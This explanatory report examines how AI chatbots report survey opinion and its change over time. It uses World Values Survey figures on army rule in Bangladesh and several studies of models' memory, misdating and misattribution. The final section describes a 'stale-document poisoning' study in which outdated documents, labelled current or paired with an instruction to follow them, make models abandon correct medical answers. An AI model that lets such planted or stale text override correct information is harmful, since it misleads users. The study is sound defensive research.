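# How AI answers can report that a population's view is divided and changing

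## What a survey figure is and what an AI answer has to say about it

Researchers learn what a population thinks about a moral or political question mostly from sample surveys. They ask a thousand or two thousand people the same question and use the share who give each answer as an estimate for the whole country or community. Anyone can now ask an AI chatbot for the result instead of looking it up. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters just after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of the chatbot users among them, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot before the vote to research current affairs or politics. That category is much wider than questions about what some group believes.

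A good reply to a question such as "What do Bangladeshis think of army rule?" conveys when the interviews took place, that the percentages are estimates from a sample, that respondents disagreed, and whether an earlier survey found a different balance. A generic statement such as "Bangladeshis oppose army rule", which describes a group without giving a quantity, leaves all of this out. Adding a date at least shows when people held the opinion.

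### How a survey produces a percentage

Two long-running programmes supply much of the evidence on how opinion differs between countries and changes over time. The World Values Survey (WVS) started in 1981 and has since covered almost 120 societies, using national samples and a standardized questionnaire. Australia, Germany, Great Britain and the United States founded the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) in 1984. Its members run a survey on a different topic each year and repeat each set of questions at regular intervals. *Welcome to the International Social Survey Programme*, a page by GESIS, the German institute that archives the ISSP data, puts the membership at 45 institutions, one per nation.

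A wave is one round of a survey that researchers repeat with largely the same questions, and it can last for years. Wave 7 of the WVS is labelled 2017–2022, but the European Values Study, a partner survey, reports in its notice *new dataset versions* that the wave's final update came in April 2024 and included 2023 data from India. In the ISSP, the interviewing period for one set of questions also varies quite strongly between countries, according to GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme*. So "Wave 7" is too imprecise to date an opinion in any one country.

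Every survey percentage describes a population that the survey team has to define. B2FIND's research data catalogue entry *World Values Survey (1981-2022). Trend File WVS1-7 Trend File* lists the WVS population as everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. The national team can't interview them all, so it draws a sample as randomly as possible.

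The 1996 survey of Bangladesh shows what that involves in practice. *World Values Survey 1996, Wave 3* (2021), a catalogue record from the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), describes the procedure. A research organisation, Bangladesh Unnayan Parishad, divided the planned sample between town and country and spread the rural part over 60 districts by population. In each district it randomly picked one thana (a subdistrict), then two unions (groups of villages), two villages in each union, and people in those villages. It left out four of the country's 64 districts because they were hard to reach. It also deliberately gave towns slightly more than their share because it considered awareness more widespread there. The survey had 1,525 respondents, of whom 55% were men and 36% were urban.

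Interviewers then described several political systems, including "Having the army rule", and asked whether each was a very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad way of governing the country. The response distribution is the share of respondents who chose each of the four options. It applies only to this question, and surveys often include others that sound similar. For example, two other questions in the 2018 data for Bangladesh mention the army, but neither measures how many people think army rule is a good way to govern. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists 90% of respondents as having a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the armed forces, and 30% as giving the highest mark, 10 out of 10, to the idea that an army takeover from an incompetent government is an essential characteristic of democracy.

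The fieldwork date is when the interviews took place, here 1 to 31 August 1996. It is the only date attached to these figures that shows when Bangladeshis held these opinions. The survey's catalogue record dates from January 2021, and *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a test of what language models know about changing attitudes, printed the percentages thirty years after the interviews.

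Analysts may also weight the answers before publishing a percentage. If men make up 55% of a sample but about half of the population, each man's answer can count for slightly less than one and each woman's for slightly more. Saha and colleagues remove people who gave no valid answer, such as those who said "don't know", and then apply the weights that come with the survey data. Both steps can change the result, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell by how much.

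### Army rule in Bangladesh, 1996 to 2018

WVS teams asked Bangladeshis the army-rule question in 1996, 2002 and 2018. The percentages below exclude people who answered "don't know".

| | 1996 | 2002 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 1–31 August | 20 August–15 September | months not given |
| Respondents | 1,525 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Very good | 1.0% | 4.2% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 14.8% | 25.9% |
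| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| "Don't know" (people) | 268 | 145 | not given |

Saha and colleagues give the distributions for 1996 and 2018. Their 1996 shares match the survey's own data file. IHSN counts 13, 73, 290 and 881 people in that file for the four options, and dividing these counts by the 1,257 people who chose an option gives the published shares to the decimal. The counts are unweighted, so weighting evidently made no visible difference here, and the surplus of townspeople that the designers built into the sample is probably still in the result.

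The 2002 shares come from IHSN's tabulation of the data file. Saha and colleagues skip that year because they pair the oldest survey with the newest. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2002, Wave 4* (2021) lists no weighting variable and shows that interviewers could move on to another household when someone refused. They normally interviewed the head of the household or, failing that, the next most senior member, so younger members of large families were less likely to be interviewed.

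Saha and colleagues calculated the percentages for 2018. In *European/World Values Survey (2021)*, the World Database of Happiness describes the same survey as computer-assisted, in-person interviews with 1,200 people aged 18 or over. It gives the year of the survey but not the months. The technical and methodology reports that IHSN lists for the survey may give the months.

In 1996, 268 of the 1,525 respondents (17.6%) answered "don't know". Army rule was called fairly or very bad by 76.8% of all respondents, but by 93.2% of those who chose one of the four options. Both figures are correct, but a writer might describe opinion rather differently depending on which one they used. The favourable share had risen by 2018 either way. Even if all 268 undecided people had privately thought army rule good, the favourable share in 1996 would have been 23.2%, still well below the 39.0% of 2018.

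This is a large change. Saha and colleagues measure change with the normalized Wasserstein distance. For a four-point scale, they split the scale after the first, second and third options, and at each split they calculate the difference between the two years in the share of people on the "good" side. The distance is the average of the three differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Bangladesh the differences are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 percentage points, which gives about 0.25. Saha and colleagues call a distance of 0.20 or more a very strong shift, and only 390 of their 10,360 pairs of surveys reach it. More than half of the pairs lie between 0.03 and 0.10. Bangladesh is therefore a clear but unusual example, and for most questions an AI answer has to describe a much smaller change.

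Bangladesh was under military rule from 1975 to 1990, and a military-backed interim government was in power in 2007, according to Lyons's *Bangladeshis Positive Despite Political Uncertainty*, a report for the polling company Gallup. The interim government came between the surveys of 2002 and 2018, but the WVS percentages don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Two ways for a language model to produce the figure

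A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. It can give a percentage for Bangladesh from its training data alone. If the training text included articles and tables about the WVS, they affected the model's numerical parameters, as did everything else in that text about Bangladesh, armies and elections. The model generates the digits as it does any other words, without looking anything up, so there is no page a reader could open to see where "39%" came from. Saha and colleagues tested six models this way by giving them the country, year, question and answer options and asking what percentage of people would choose each option. The models' figures for different years tended to stay close together even where opinion had changed.

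The other way begins with a search. Software around the model fetches documents from the web or a database and gives their text to the model along with the user's question. The model then writes its reply from that text. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Luettgau and colleagues mention it among those that developers use against factual errors. The retrieved document may contain the fieldwork date, the number of respondents and the wording of the survey question. A reader or a second program can compare the document with the reply.

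Retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer. The search may turn up the 2002 survey when the user wants the latest one, or a news article that gives a percentage without a date. It may also find the question about confidence in the armed forces instead of the one the user meant, and opinion on the two looks entirely different. Even with the right document, a model can fill gaps from its training data, so one sentence may mix the two sources, and the reader can't tell by looking at a percentage which one it came from.

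### What "Bangladeshis reject army rule" leaves out

If a chatbot answers with exactly those words, it describes the majority accurately. Of those who chose an option, 93% called army rule bad in 1996, 81% in 2002 and 61% in 2018. But the same four words would fit all three years, so the answer leaves out the decline.

Someone who reads them cannot tell whether the evidence is eight years old or thirty, or that the percentages come from a sample. The survey documentation puts the sampling error at 2.6 percentage points either way for both 1996 and 2002, so the 70.1% who said "very bad" in 1996 represents anything from about 67.5% to 72.7% of the population, counting sampling error alone. The word "Bangladeshis" also suggests a single shared view, but in 2018 nearly four in ten of those who gave an opinion thought army rule a fairly good or very good way to govern. Readers also cannot tell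 that this group was far smaller in 1996, at under 7%.

Naming the most common answer would not help much, because it was "very bad" in all three surveys. Saha and colleagues use the Bangladeshi case to make this point, and they find that the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs of surveys in which opinion shifted. The most common answer can also change when opinion has shifted little. When Americans judged how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs, the most common answer was "not very strong" in 1987, with 43.3%, and "strong conflict" in 1992, with 40.4%. A chatbot that relied on the most common answer would report a change of opinion, although the share for "strong conflict" had risen by only 1.2 points.

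### Disagreement, imprecision and age

People call a survey result "uncertain" for several different reasons, and a careful answer has to distinguish them. One is that the population is divided, with sizeable shares giving opposing responses, as in Bangladesh in 2018. This division is a fact about the population, so interviewers would still have found people on both sides if they had reached every adult in the country that year. Writing "it is unclear whether Bangladeshis support army rule" wrongly suggests that researchers don't know how opinion is split, when they measured it fairly well.

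A survey percentage is an imprecise estimate because a different draw of 1,200 people would have given a slightly different one. The true share lies somewhere around the published figure, and a larger sample narrows that range. The usual measure of this imprecision is the margin of error, which is half the width of the 95% interval that sampling alone would produce around the percentage. It does not measure how divided the population is, since a small enough sample can give an imprecise estimate of a nearly unanimous population, and a large one can give a precise estimate of an evenly split population. In Bangladesh the favourable share rose by 32 points between 1996 and 2018, so errors of two or three points in each survey do not cast doubt on the direction of the change, though they would matter a great deal if the change were only three points.

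A survey figure can also go out of date, and its margin of error does not cover this, because the margin refers to opinion at the time of the fieldwork and not on the day someone asks a chatbot. The 1996 result is as precise now as when the interviews ended, but it describes the population of thirty years ago, in which few people with an opinion favoured army rule. Only new interviews can show whether opinion has changed since, and their results are slow to arrive. The eighth wave of the WVS started in January 2024. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* lists it as planned for 2024–2026, while *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, an article from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, reports that completion is expected by the end of 2028. Saha and colleagues, writing in 2026, found that none of it had been released. The newest WVS figure a chatbot can give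 for Bangladesh is therefore from 2018, and the chatbot should tell this to a user who asks in the present tense.

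## Why a model's memory is a poor source for how opinion has changed

The designer of a system that answers questions about group opinion must first decide whether the language model may state or estimate that opinion from its training alone. Allowing this keeps the system cheap and quick, and users get a reply even when a search would find no survey. Together, five studies from 2026 suggest that a model's memory often places a country's opinion roughly correctly at one point in time but is a poor guide to how that opinion has changed.

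### Getting percentages out of a model

Researchers test a model's memory by getting percentages from it and comparing them with a survey. The simplest method is to ask the model what share of a population would choose each answer option, and researchers call the written result a verbalized distribution. They can also tell the model to answer as one member of the group, repeat the request many times and count the answers. A third method is to read off the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next word.

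Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared verbalized distributions with role-play. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each question and group, they asked GPT-4o-mini for the whole distribution of answers, and separately told it twenty times to answer as a member of the group. The verbalized distribution was closer to the survey results than the role-played answers were in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases.

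Role-play failed mainly because the model often gave the same answer all twenty times, so a divided group looked unanimous. The verbalized distributions had a much smaller error, making groups look slightly more divided than they were. The distributions were also less accurate for conservative groups. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned some of the survey results from published summaries, since the results came out in March 2023 and its training data ran to October 2023.

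Rewording a prompt can shift the percentages a model gives even when its old and new answers are highly correlated. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) report in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* that Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) reworded their prompts for WVS questions and found correlations above 0.96 between the old and new distributions. But when Saha and colleagues tried two alternative instructions with Llama-3.3-70B on 300 pairs of surveys, its answers moved by an average of 0.069 and 0.060 on their 0-to-1 distance scale. Opinion moved between 0.03 and 0.10 in more than half of their full set of pairs, so changing the instructions can alter a model's figures as much as years of real change altered the survey's.

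### Placing a country at one point in time

The best evidence in favour of memory comes from Daryani and colleagues. They tested four models (Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries that had taken part in at least three of WVS waves 4 to 7, which ran from about 1999 to 2023. They asked the models to write out the distribution of answers to ten WVS items, such as how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion can be justified and whether most people can be trusted. One prompt named the country, another named the country and the fieldwork year, and a third named neither. The researchers sent each request ten times and averaged the results.

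They then converted the survey results and the models' percentages into positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sums up a society's values in two scores. One score runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Each score is the average of the standardized answers to its questions. For scale, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

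When the prompt named only the country, the models' positions were on average 0.153 to 0.238 units from the country's latest survey position, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country. So the models had learned a good deal about how countries differ, although three of the four placed countries too far towards self-expression. Accuracy also varied by country, with an average error of 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries with the largest errors.

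These results suggest that a model's memory can give a rough description of where a country stands, but they come from countries with several published surveys, which the training text may well have discussed. Designers would be most tempted to rely on a model's estimate for a country or religious community that no one has surveyed, but nobody can check that estimate in the same way.

### The date of an undated answer

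If a user asks what a country thinks without naming a year, the answer should reflect the latest survey. Daryani and colleagues checked this for the 36 countries whose positions had moved measurably. For each country, they found the survey wave whose position was closest to the model's answer when given no year. On average, that wave was 4.5 years older than the country's latest survey for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude.

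The average lag doesn't show that Claude's picture of the world is seven years old. The lag can't be negative, because no wave is later than the latest one, so errors can only raise the average. The latest wave was the closest in 56% of countries for Gemini, 58% for Qwen, 42% for GPT and 36% for Claude. The median lag for Gemini and Qwen is therefore zero, and their average comes from the remaining countries, where the closest wave was often many years older. (One summary table in the paper gives 26% and 28% for Gemini and Qwen, but the paper's counts of 20 and 21 countries out of 36 support the higher figures.) Picking one of each country's waves at random would hit the latest in about 30% of cases, so Claude's undated answers show little preference for the latest survey.

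Saha and colleagues found something similar for single questions. Across their six models, undated answers were closest to the newest available survey in only 46 to 48% of cases. These results, too, should be compared with chance. For Llama, the newest survey was closest in 55% of cases with two available surveys, where chance would give 50%, and in 36% of cases with three or more, where chance would give 31%.

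Liu, Kaneko and Chu reached a more favourable result when they compared models with WVS waves 5 to 7. As Daryani and colleagues report it, the match was best for the most recent wave, in five countries with which the models already agreed well. This is compatible with Daryani and colleagues' own results, in which the latest wave fitted best when they averaged the distances over all 36 countries, and older waves came closer only when they looked at countries one by one. But a chatbot's user asks about one country, and in that case nobody can tell which year an undated answer describes. A designer therefore can't stop a remembered figure from misleading users by adding "as of 2018" or "today" to it.

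### How much of a country's movement the models capture

Daryani and colleagues tested whether the models' figures change when opinion does by asking about each country once for every year the WVS had surveyed it. They compared how far the country moved on the map between its first and last survey with how far the models' answers moved over the same period. In the ten countries where the survey positions had moved in a clear direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, the models captured a median of 45% to 68% of the distance.

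Where opinion had changed little, the models' answers tended to move too much. In Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, the surveys showed a median movement of 0.097 units, while the models' answers moved by 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few for a proper test, but the pattern means a designer could not correct for the shortfall elsewhere simply by scaling up every change in a model's answers.

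The models mostly got the overall direction right, but nearly every country in the sample drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by moving all of them that way. Daryani and colleagues tested whether the models' answers changed at the right time. They compared each change in a model's answers with the country's change in the same period, and then with its change in a different period. If a model has learned when a country changed, the second match should be worse. Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis. Qwen captured the largest share of movement in the ten countries but showed no sign of getting the timing right.

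Reversals are even harder for models to reproduce. Values moved one way and then back in six countries: Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, that makes 24 cases. The model's answers turned sharply at the right survey in seven of them, and in only four of those seven did the answers also move at least half as far as the country had around the turn. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe reversed almost completely at the right time but moved only 19% as far as the survey results.

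| Daryani and colleagues' results | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to latest survey position, country named | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| The same, country and year named | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.231 |
| Mean lag of undated answers, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Median lag, in years | 0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Median share of change captured, ten countries | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
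| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

### Change on a single question

A position on the map combines answers to several questions, so a rise on one can hide a fall on another. Saha and colleagues avoid this by comparing one question at a time. Their 10,360 pairs of surveys cover 408 questions in 72 countries. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

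The measure of change is the normalized Wasserstein distance, which was about 0.25 for views on army rule in Bangladesh. This means the average answer there moved towards "very good" by about a quarter of the scale.

The same calculation measures a model's error when the model's percentages replace those from one of the surveys. Saha and colleagues count an answer as accurate when it is within 0.10 of the survey result. They also calculate a magnitude ratio, which is the distance between the model's answers for the two years divided by the distance between the two surveys. A ratio of 1 means the model's figures changed as much as the surveys' did, and 0 means the model gave identical figures for both years.

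Suppose a model gave 2%, 10%, 33% and 55% for the four options from "very good" to "very bad" in Bangladesh in 1996, and 4%, 16%, 35% and 45% in 2018. These invented answers differ by 2, 8 and 10 points at the three splits of the scale, which makes a distance of 0.067 and a ratio of about 0.26. The first answer is accurate by the 0.10 standard, with an error of 0.07, and the second narrowly misses it, with an error of 0.11. Neither answer looks absurd by itself, but together they would lead a reader to believe that support for army rule rose from 12% to 20%, when in the surveys it rose from 7% to 39%.

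Saha and colleagues grouped the pairs by how far opinion had really moved. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Saha and colleagues' results | Stable (up to 0.03) | Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | Very strong (0.20 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for both years accurate | 54–80% | 44–66% | 23–37% | 10–20% |
| Undated answer accurate for both years | 64–88% | 48–68% | 16–25% | 0% |
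| Identical answers for both years | not given | 16–56% | 12–46% | 10–33% |
| Median magnitude ratio, identical answers left out | not given | 0.60–0.95 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.26–0.40 |

The invented example therefore matches the lower end of the models' results after very strong shifts. If anything, the table makes the models look better than they are, because Saha and colleagues first excluded the quarter of question and country combinations on which a model's undated answer was furthest from every available survey. They wanted to test knowledge of change separately from ignorance of the country.

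The second row shows the results of ignoring the year and using the undated answer for both years. This was more accurate than asking about each year separately for stable and moderate pairs, which make up nearly four fifths of the benchmark. For most questions, then, a model's adjustments for the year make its answers less accurate on balance. The undated answer always fails on very strong shifts, because a single distribution can't lie within 0.10 of two surveys that are more than 0.20 apart.

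Among pairs in which opinion had shifted at least moderately, the models' answers for the two years were both closer to the same year's survey in 80 to 87% of cases. Each answer was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9 to 15%.

The models did better on large changes only in getting the direction right. Saha and colleagues scored direction from −1 (opposite to the actual change) to 1 (the same). The median score was between 0.84 and 0.92 after very strong shifts but only 0.21 to 0.50 after moderate ones. These scores exclude pairs for which a model gave identical answers. Models also reported changes that had not happened. In 30 to 36% of the stable pairs, their two answers differed by more than 0.03. A model's claim from memory that opinion "has grown more favourable" is therefore most reliable after very strong shifts, which are rare.

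### Telling the model which year is meant

Daryani and colleagues found that adding the latest fieldwork year to the prompt, an obvious remedy, made almost no difference. It changed the distance to the survey position by between −0.005 and +0.009 units, where a positive number is an improvement. This is a weak test of whether models respond to dates, because a prompt without a year already implies roughly the present.

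Saha and colleagues also tested older years. Naming the year brought the answer closer to the survey in 20 to 44% of cases and took it further away about as often. But when opinion had shifted very strongly between two years, naming the older year reduced the error in all six models, by an average of 0.03 to 0.05, so the models do hold some information about the past. That gain is small compared with shifts of 0.20 or more, and naming the newer year helped little even in these cases.

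Telling a chatbot to "always give the year" will put a year in the answer, but the percentages may be the same ones the model would have given for another year. In 11% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the year named in the prompt, the dated and undated answers were identical. In those cases, the date makes the figure look better founded without making it more accurate.

### Politics and countries outside the West

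When opinion was stable, the models in Saha and colleagues' study were about equally accurate in several parts of the world. On WVS questions, they were accurate for both years in 71% of stable pairs from Western countries, 72% from the Middle East and North Africa, and 73% from Sub-Saharan Africa. After strong or very strong shifts in opinion, accuracy fell everywhere, but much more outside the West.

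| Region (WVS questions) | Both years accurate after strong or very strong shifts |
|---|---|
| Western countries | 35% |
| Latin America | 29% |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 28% |
| East Asia | 21% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 16% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 16% |

Larger shifts in those regions do not explain the whole gap. The average shift in this group was only slightly larger in South and Southeast Asia (0.17) than in Western countries (0.154), though it was somewhat larger in the Middle East and North Africa (0.188). The regions were closer together on ISSP questions, with 30% for Western countries and 23 to 29% for the others with enough data. The regional gap is therefore well supported for the WVS but less so as a general rule.

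Accuracy also varied by subject. WVS questions about democracy and political engagement were among the easiest when opinion was stable, with 71% of pairs accurate for both years, and the hardest after large shifts, with 17%. For these questions, and for those on social inequality and work, the models' estimates moved in the right direction in only about half of the pairs with large shifts, compared with 94% for family questions in the ISSP. The question about army rule in Bangladesh combines the conditions under which memory did worst, because it is political, it comes from South Asia, and opinion on it shifted very strongly. A designer who tested a system on American or German attitudes to family life would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

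### Opinion that moves within weeks

The WVS and ISSP record changes over years or decades. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, looked at a much shorter period, the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used answers that an earlier project had collected from several models almost every day. Each model had been prompted to predict what percentage of voters would say in an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. They compared the predictions with five polls conducted between July and October 2024.

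All nine models that gave usable percentages for Kamala Harris overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo predicted well above 80%. The errors for Donald Trump were mostly smaller, and whether a model was too high or too low depended on the poll. Many models repeated the same figures for days before changing them, and GPT-4o's prediction for Trump never changed.

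Some of the models could search the internet. Their answers changed more often but were not consistently closer to the polls. Search alone is evidently not enough if the model may still make up its own estimate afterwards, and even a figure it copies from a document can have the wrong date or source.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is also loose, because the prompt asked for a forecast of what voters would say after the election, while the polls had interviewed adults, registered voters or likely voters weeks or months before it. That mismatch could explain a gap of a few points, but hardly one of thirty or more. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had little training text about Harris as a presidential candidate, since she had only recently entered the race. Newer models will have the same problem with newer events, because a model's memory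 contains nothing from after its training data ends.

### From percentages to ordinary answers

None of the five studies tested the kind of answer most chatbot users see. The researchers asked for percentages in a fixed format, and Saha and colleagues told the models to leave out any explanation. A user gets sentences, such as "support for army rule has grown in recent years", which may contain no figure. A model could describe the direction of change correctly but give poor percentages, or give good percentages but describe the direction wrongly. It could also correctly state one well-known survey result that it would not reproduce when asked for a full distribution. How often each of these happens is unknown.

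The models may also contain information about past opinion that these prompts didn't retrieve. Daryani and colleagues point out that their results show what models express when given a survey-style request, and that simply mentioning the year may not be enough to retrieve what a model has stored. Letting a model reason first might help, though in Gong and colleagues' study, asking for a justification reduced the average error by only 0.003. Except for some in the election study, the models worked without search. The results are therefore evidence against using memory as a source, but they don't show how well a model reports a survey it has been given.

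The evidence is strong enough for a designer to rule out using figures from the model's memory in any statement that describes change or gives a date. The system can still use memory to interpret the user's question and choose search terms, because it can correct mistakes there once it has the documents. If the search finds no survey, the safest reply is to say so. A system that offers an estimate anyway should label it as the model's own, keep it to a rough description of where opinion stands, and leave out percentages, years and trends.

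## How survey figures in AI answers get the wrong date or the wrong source

A chatbot that copies a percentage from a retrieved document does not rely on the model's memory for that figure, but it can still give the wrong year or pollster. Misdating means attaching a survey figure to a time other than its fieldwork date. Misattribution means crediting a figure to the wrong organisation, survey, question or population. Some of these errors are already in the retrieved document, and the model makes others while writing its reply. Readers are unlikely to notice them because the percentage itself may be correct.

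### One percentage, five dates

In 2018, 39.0% of the Bangladeshis who gave an opinion called army rule a fairly good or very good way to govern. The sources for this figure carry five different dates.

| Date | Where it appears | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Descriptions of the Bangladeshi survey | The interviews |
| 2017–2022 | The label of WVS wave 7 | All the countries in the wave |
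| 2021 | The title of the World Database of Happiness page about the survey | Not the interviews |
| 2023 | IHSN's catalogue record | The record |
| 2026 | Saha and colleagues' paper | The publication of the percentages |

The easiest mistake is to give the publication date as the survey date, since it usually appears at the top of the page. If a chatbot wrote "in 2026, 39% of Bangladeshis favoured army rule", readers would assume that the respondents had seen Sheikh Hasina's government fall in August 2024, but the interviews took place six years before that. Shortening the survey wave's label from "2017–2022" to "2022" would be a smaller error, dating the interviews four years too late.

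A page with a recent date can also contain an old figure. IHSN's record of the 1996 survey dates from January 2021, and its record of the 2018 survey dates from 2023. Software that sorts the surveys by the dates of their records would place them two years apart instead of twenty-two.

It is just as easy to credit the figure to the wrong source. WVS interviewers asked the question, IHSN catalogued the survey, and Saha and colleagues calculated the percentages. An answer that credits the survey to IHSN mistakes the catalogue for the pollster. Crediting only the WVS is better but may still confuse a reader who checks, because the WVS's own table may show a different number.

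A survey figure can also lose its date and source on the way to a chatbot's answer without anyone doing anything unusual. Suppose a newspaper reports in 2026 that "a study finds" four in ten Bangladeshis back army rule. The writer has rounded the percentage and left out both the year of the interviews and the fact that the figure excludes people without an opinion. A news portal copies the story and marks the page "updated today". The search software then passes only part of the page to the chatbot's model, which is normal practice. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave their models at most four passages of 1,000 characters from each version of a web page. Even if the year of the interviews appears in another passage, the model never receives it. The chatbot tells its user that 40% of Bangladeshis support army rule "as of today"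 and credits the portal.

A figure can also have the right year and pollster but belong to the wrong question. A search for "support for the army in Bangladesh" may return the 90% who had confidence in the armed forces instead of the 39% who favoured army rule. A figure can also describe the wrong population. Survey tables often list the whole sample above separate rows for men, women, townspeople and villagers. A passage cut from the middle of such a table may contain a number without the heading that shows whose opinion it is.

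### What news stories do to dates and sources

Press coverage of chatbot tests contains real examples of the same errors. In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, published the results of a large test in *Introducing NewsBench*. The news agency Bloomberg covered it on 20 May in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted Bloomberg's text the next day as *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The technology site The Next Web then covered the test in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). It cited "a Bloomberg study summary" as its source and never mentioned Forum AI, so readers could easily conclude that Bloomberg had carried out the study.

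The same article dates a citation test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, to the spring of 2024. This can't be right, because the test included Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The article also attributes "60% citation-failure rates" to AI companies' products generally, but that figure was an average over eight products, and the best of them failed in 37% of cases.

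A chatbot could summarise this article faithfully and still give its user the wrong year, a misleading source and an average instead of the result for the product in question. These errors are in the article itself, so the user would have to check the original publication to find them.

### An official statistic from the office to the answer

The Market Research Society, a British professional body, published *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), in which Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots and search tools how much UK GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973. They compared the replies with the current figures of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). One figure in the test can be traced into a chatbot's reply. It is an economic figure, but a survey percentage could end up in a reply the same way.

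| Quarterly change in UK GDP, 1973 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current page | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |

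ChatGPT took its numbers from a real ONS page whose data end in 2018. The ONS later revised the first two quarters by 0.1 points but left both the old and the revised pages online at nearly identical addresses, so ChatGPT's figures were official but out of date. The same problem can arise when a survey archive releases a corrected data file and an older version stays online. The WVS added data to its seventh wave as late as April 2024, so tables made before and after that update can differ even though both are labelled "Wave 7".

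Claude's search found the correct ONS page too, but it picked up the annual figures instead of the quarterly ones, and Claude declined to answer. A similar mistake with a survey would be to find the right one but use the figures for a different question. Declining was safer, since annual growth rates presented as quarterly ones would have looked plausible to most people.

In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis blames the errors mainly on search algorithms that select web pages with out-of-date figures. The evidence for this is good for ChatGPT but weak for the other tools. He and Furness suspect that Copilot's first answer also came from a superseded page, but its numbers don't match the page ChatGPT used, so it would have to be a different one. Revisions of 0.1 points cannot explain the much larger errors by Perplexity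 and Google. DeepSeek's online version and Duck.ai gave wrong figures without citing any page, and the two models that ran offline could not retrieve web pages at all.

Google's AI summary was badly wrong, although the first search result linked to the correct ONS page. About 60% of Americans report reading AI-written summaries of search results, according to ISD (the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation), and people who stop at the summary never see that link.

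The test used a single question and only a few attempts per tool, so it shows how such errors arise but not how often. It includes no replies from the developers. When Nellis and Furness checked again in September 2025, Gemini and Google's search tool at least gave the same figures. The test itself has several dates. They ran it on 4 and 5 June, every page of the report is dated July, and Research Live gives its publication date as 21 October.

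### When an old document overrides a correct answer

An old page does no harm if the model identifies it as old and treats it accordingly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether models do this. They collected 317 cases in which an official recommendation or rule had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. Each case included a question, the current answer and the previously correct answer.

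They first asked each model the question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with an added line that gave a year and the old recommendation. They counted a "flip" if the model stopped giving the current answer. GPT-4o sorted the replies, and its labels matched the final human judgement in 185 of 200 cases.

| Medical answers that flipped | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) |
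|---|---|---|
| Old document, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| Same, labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Old document and an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |

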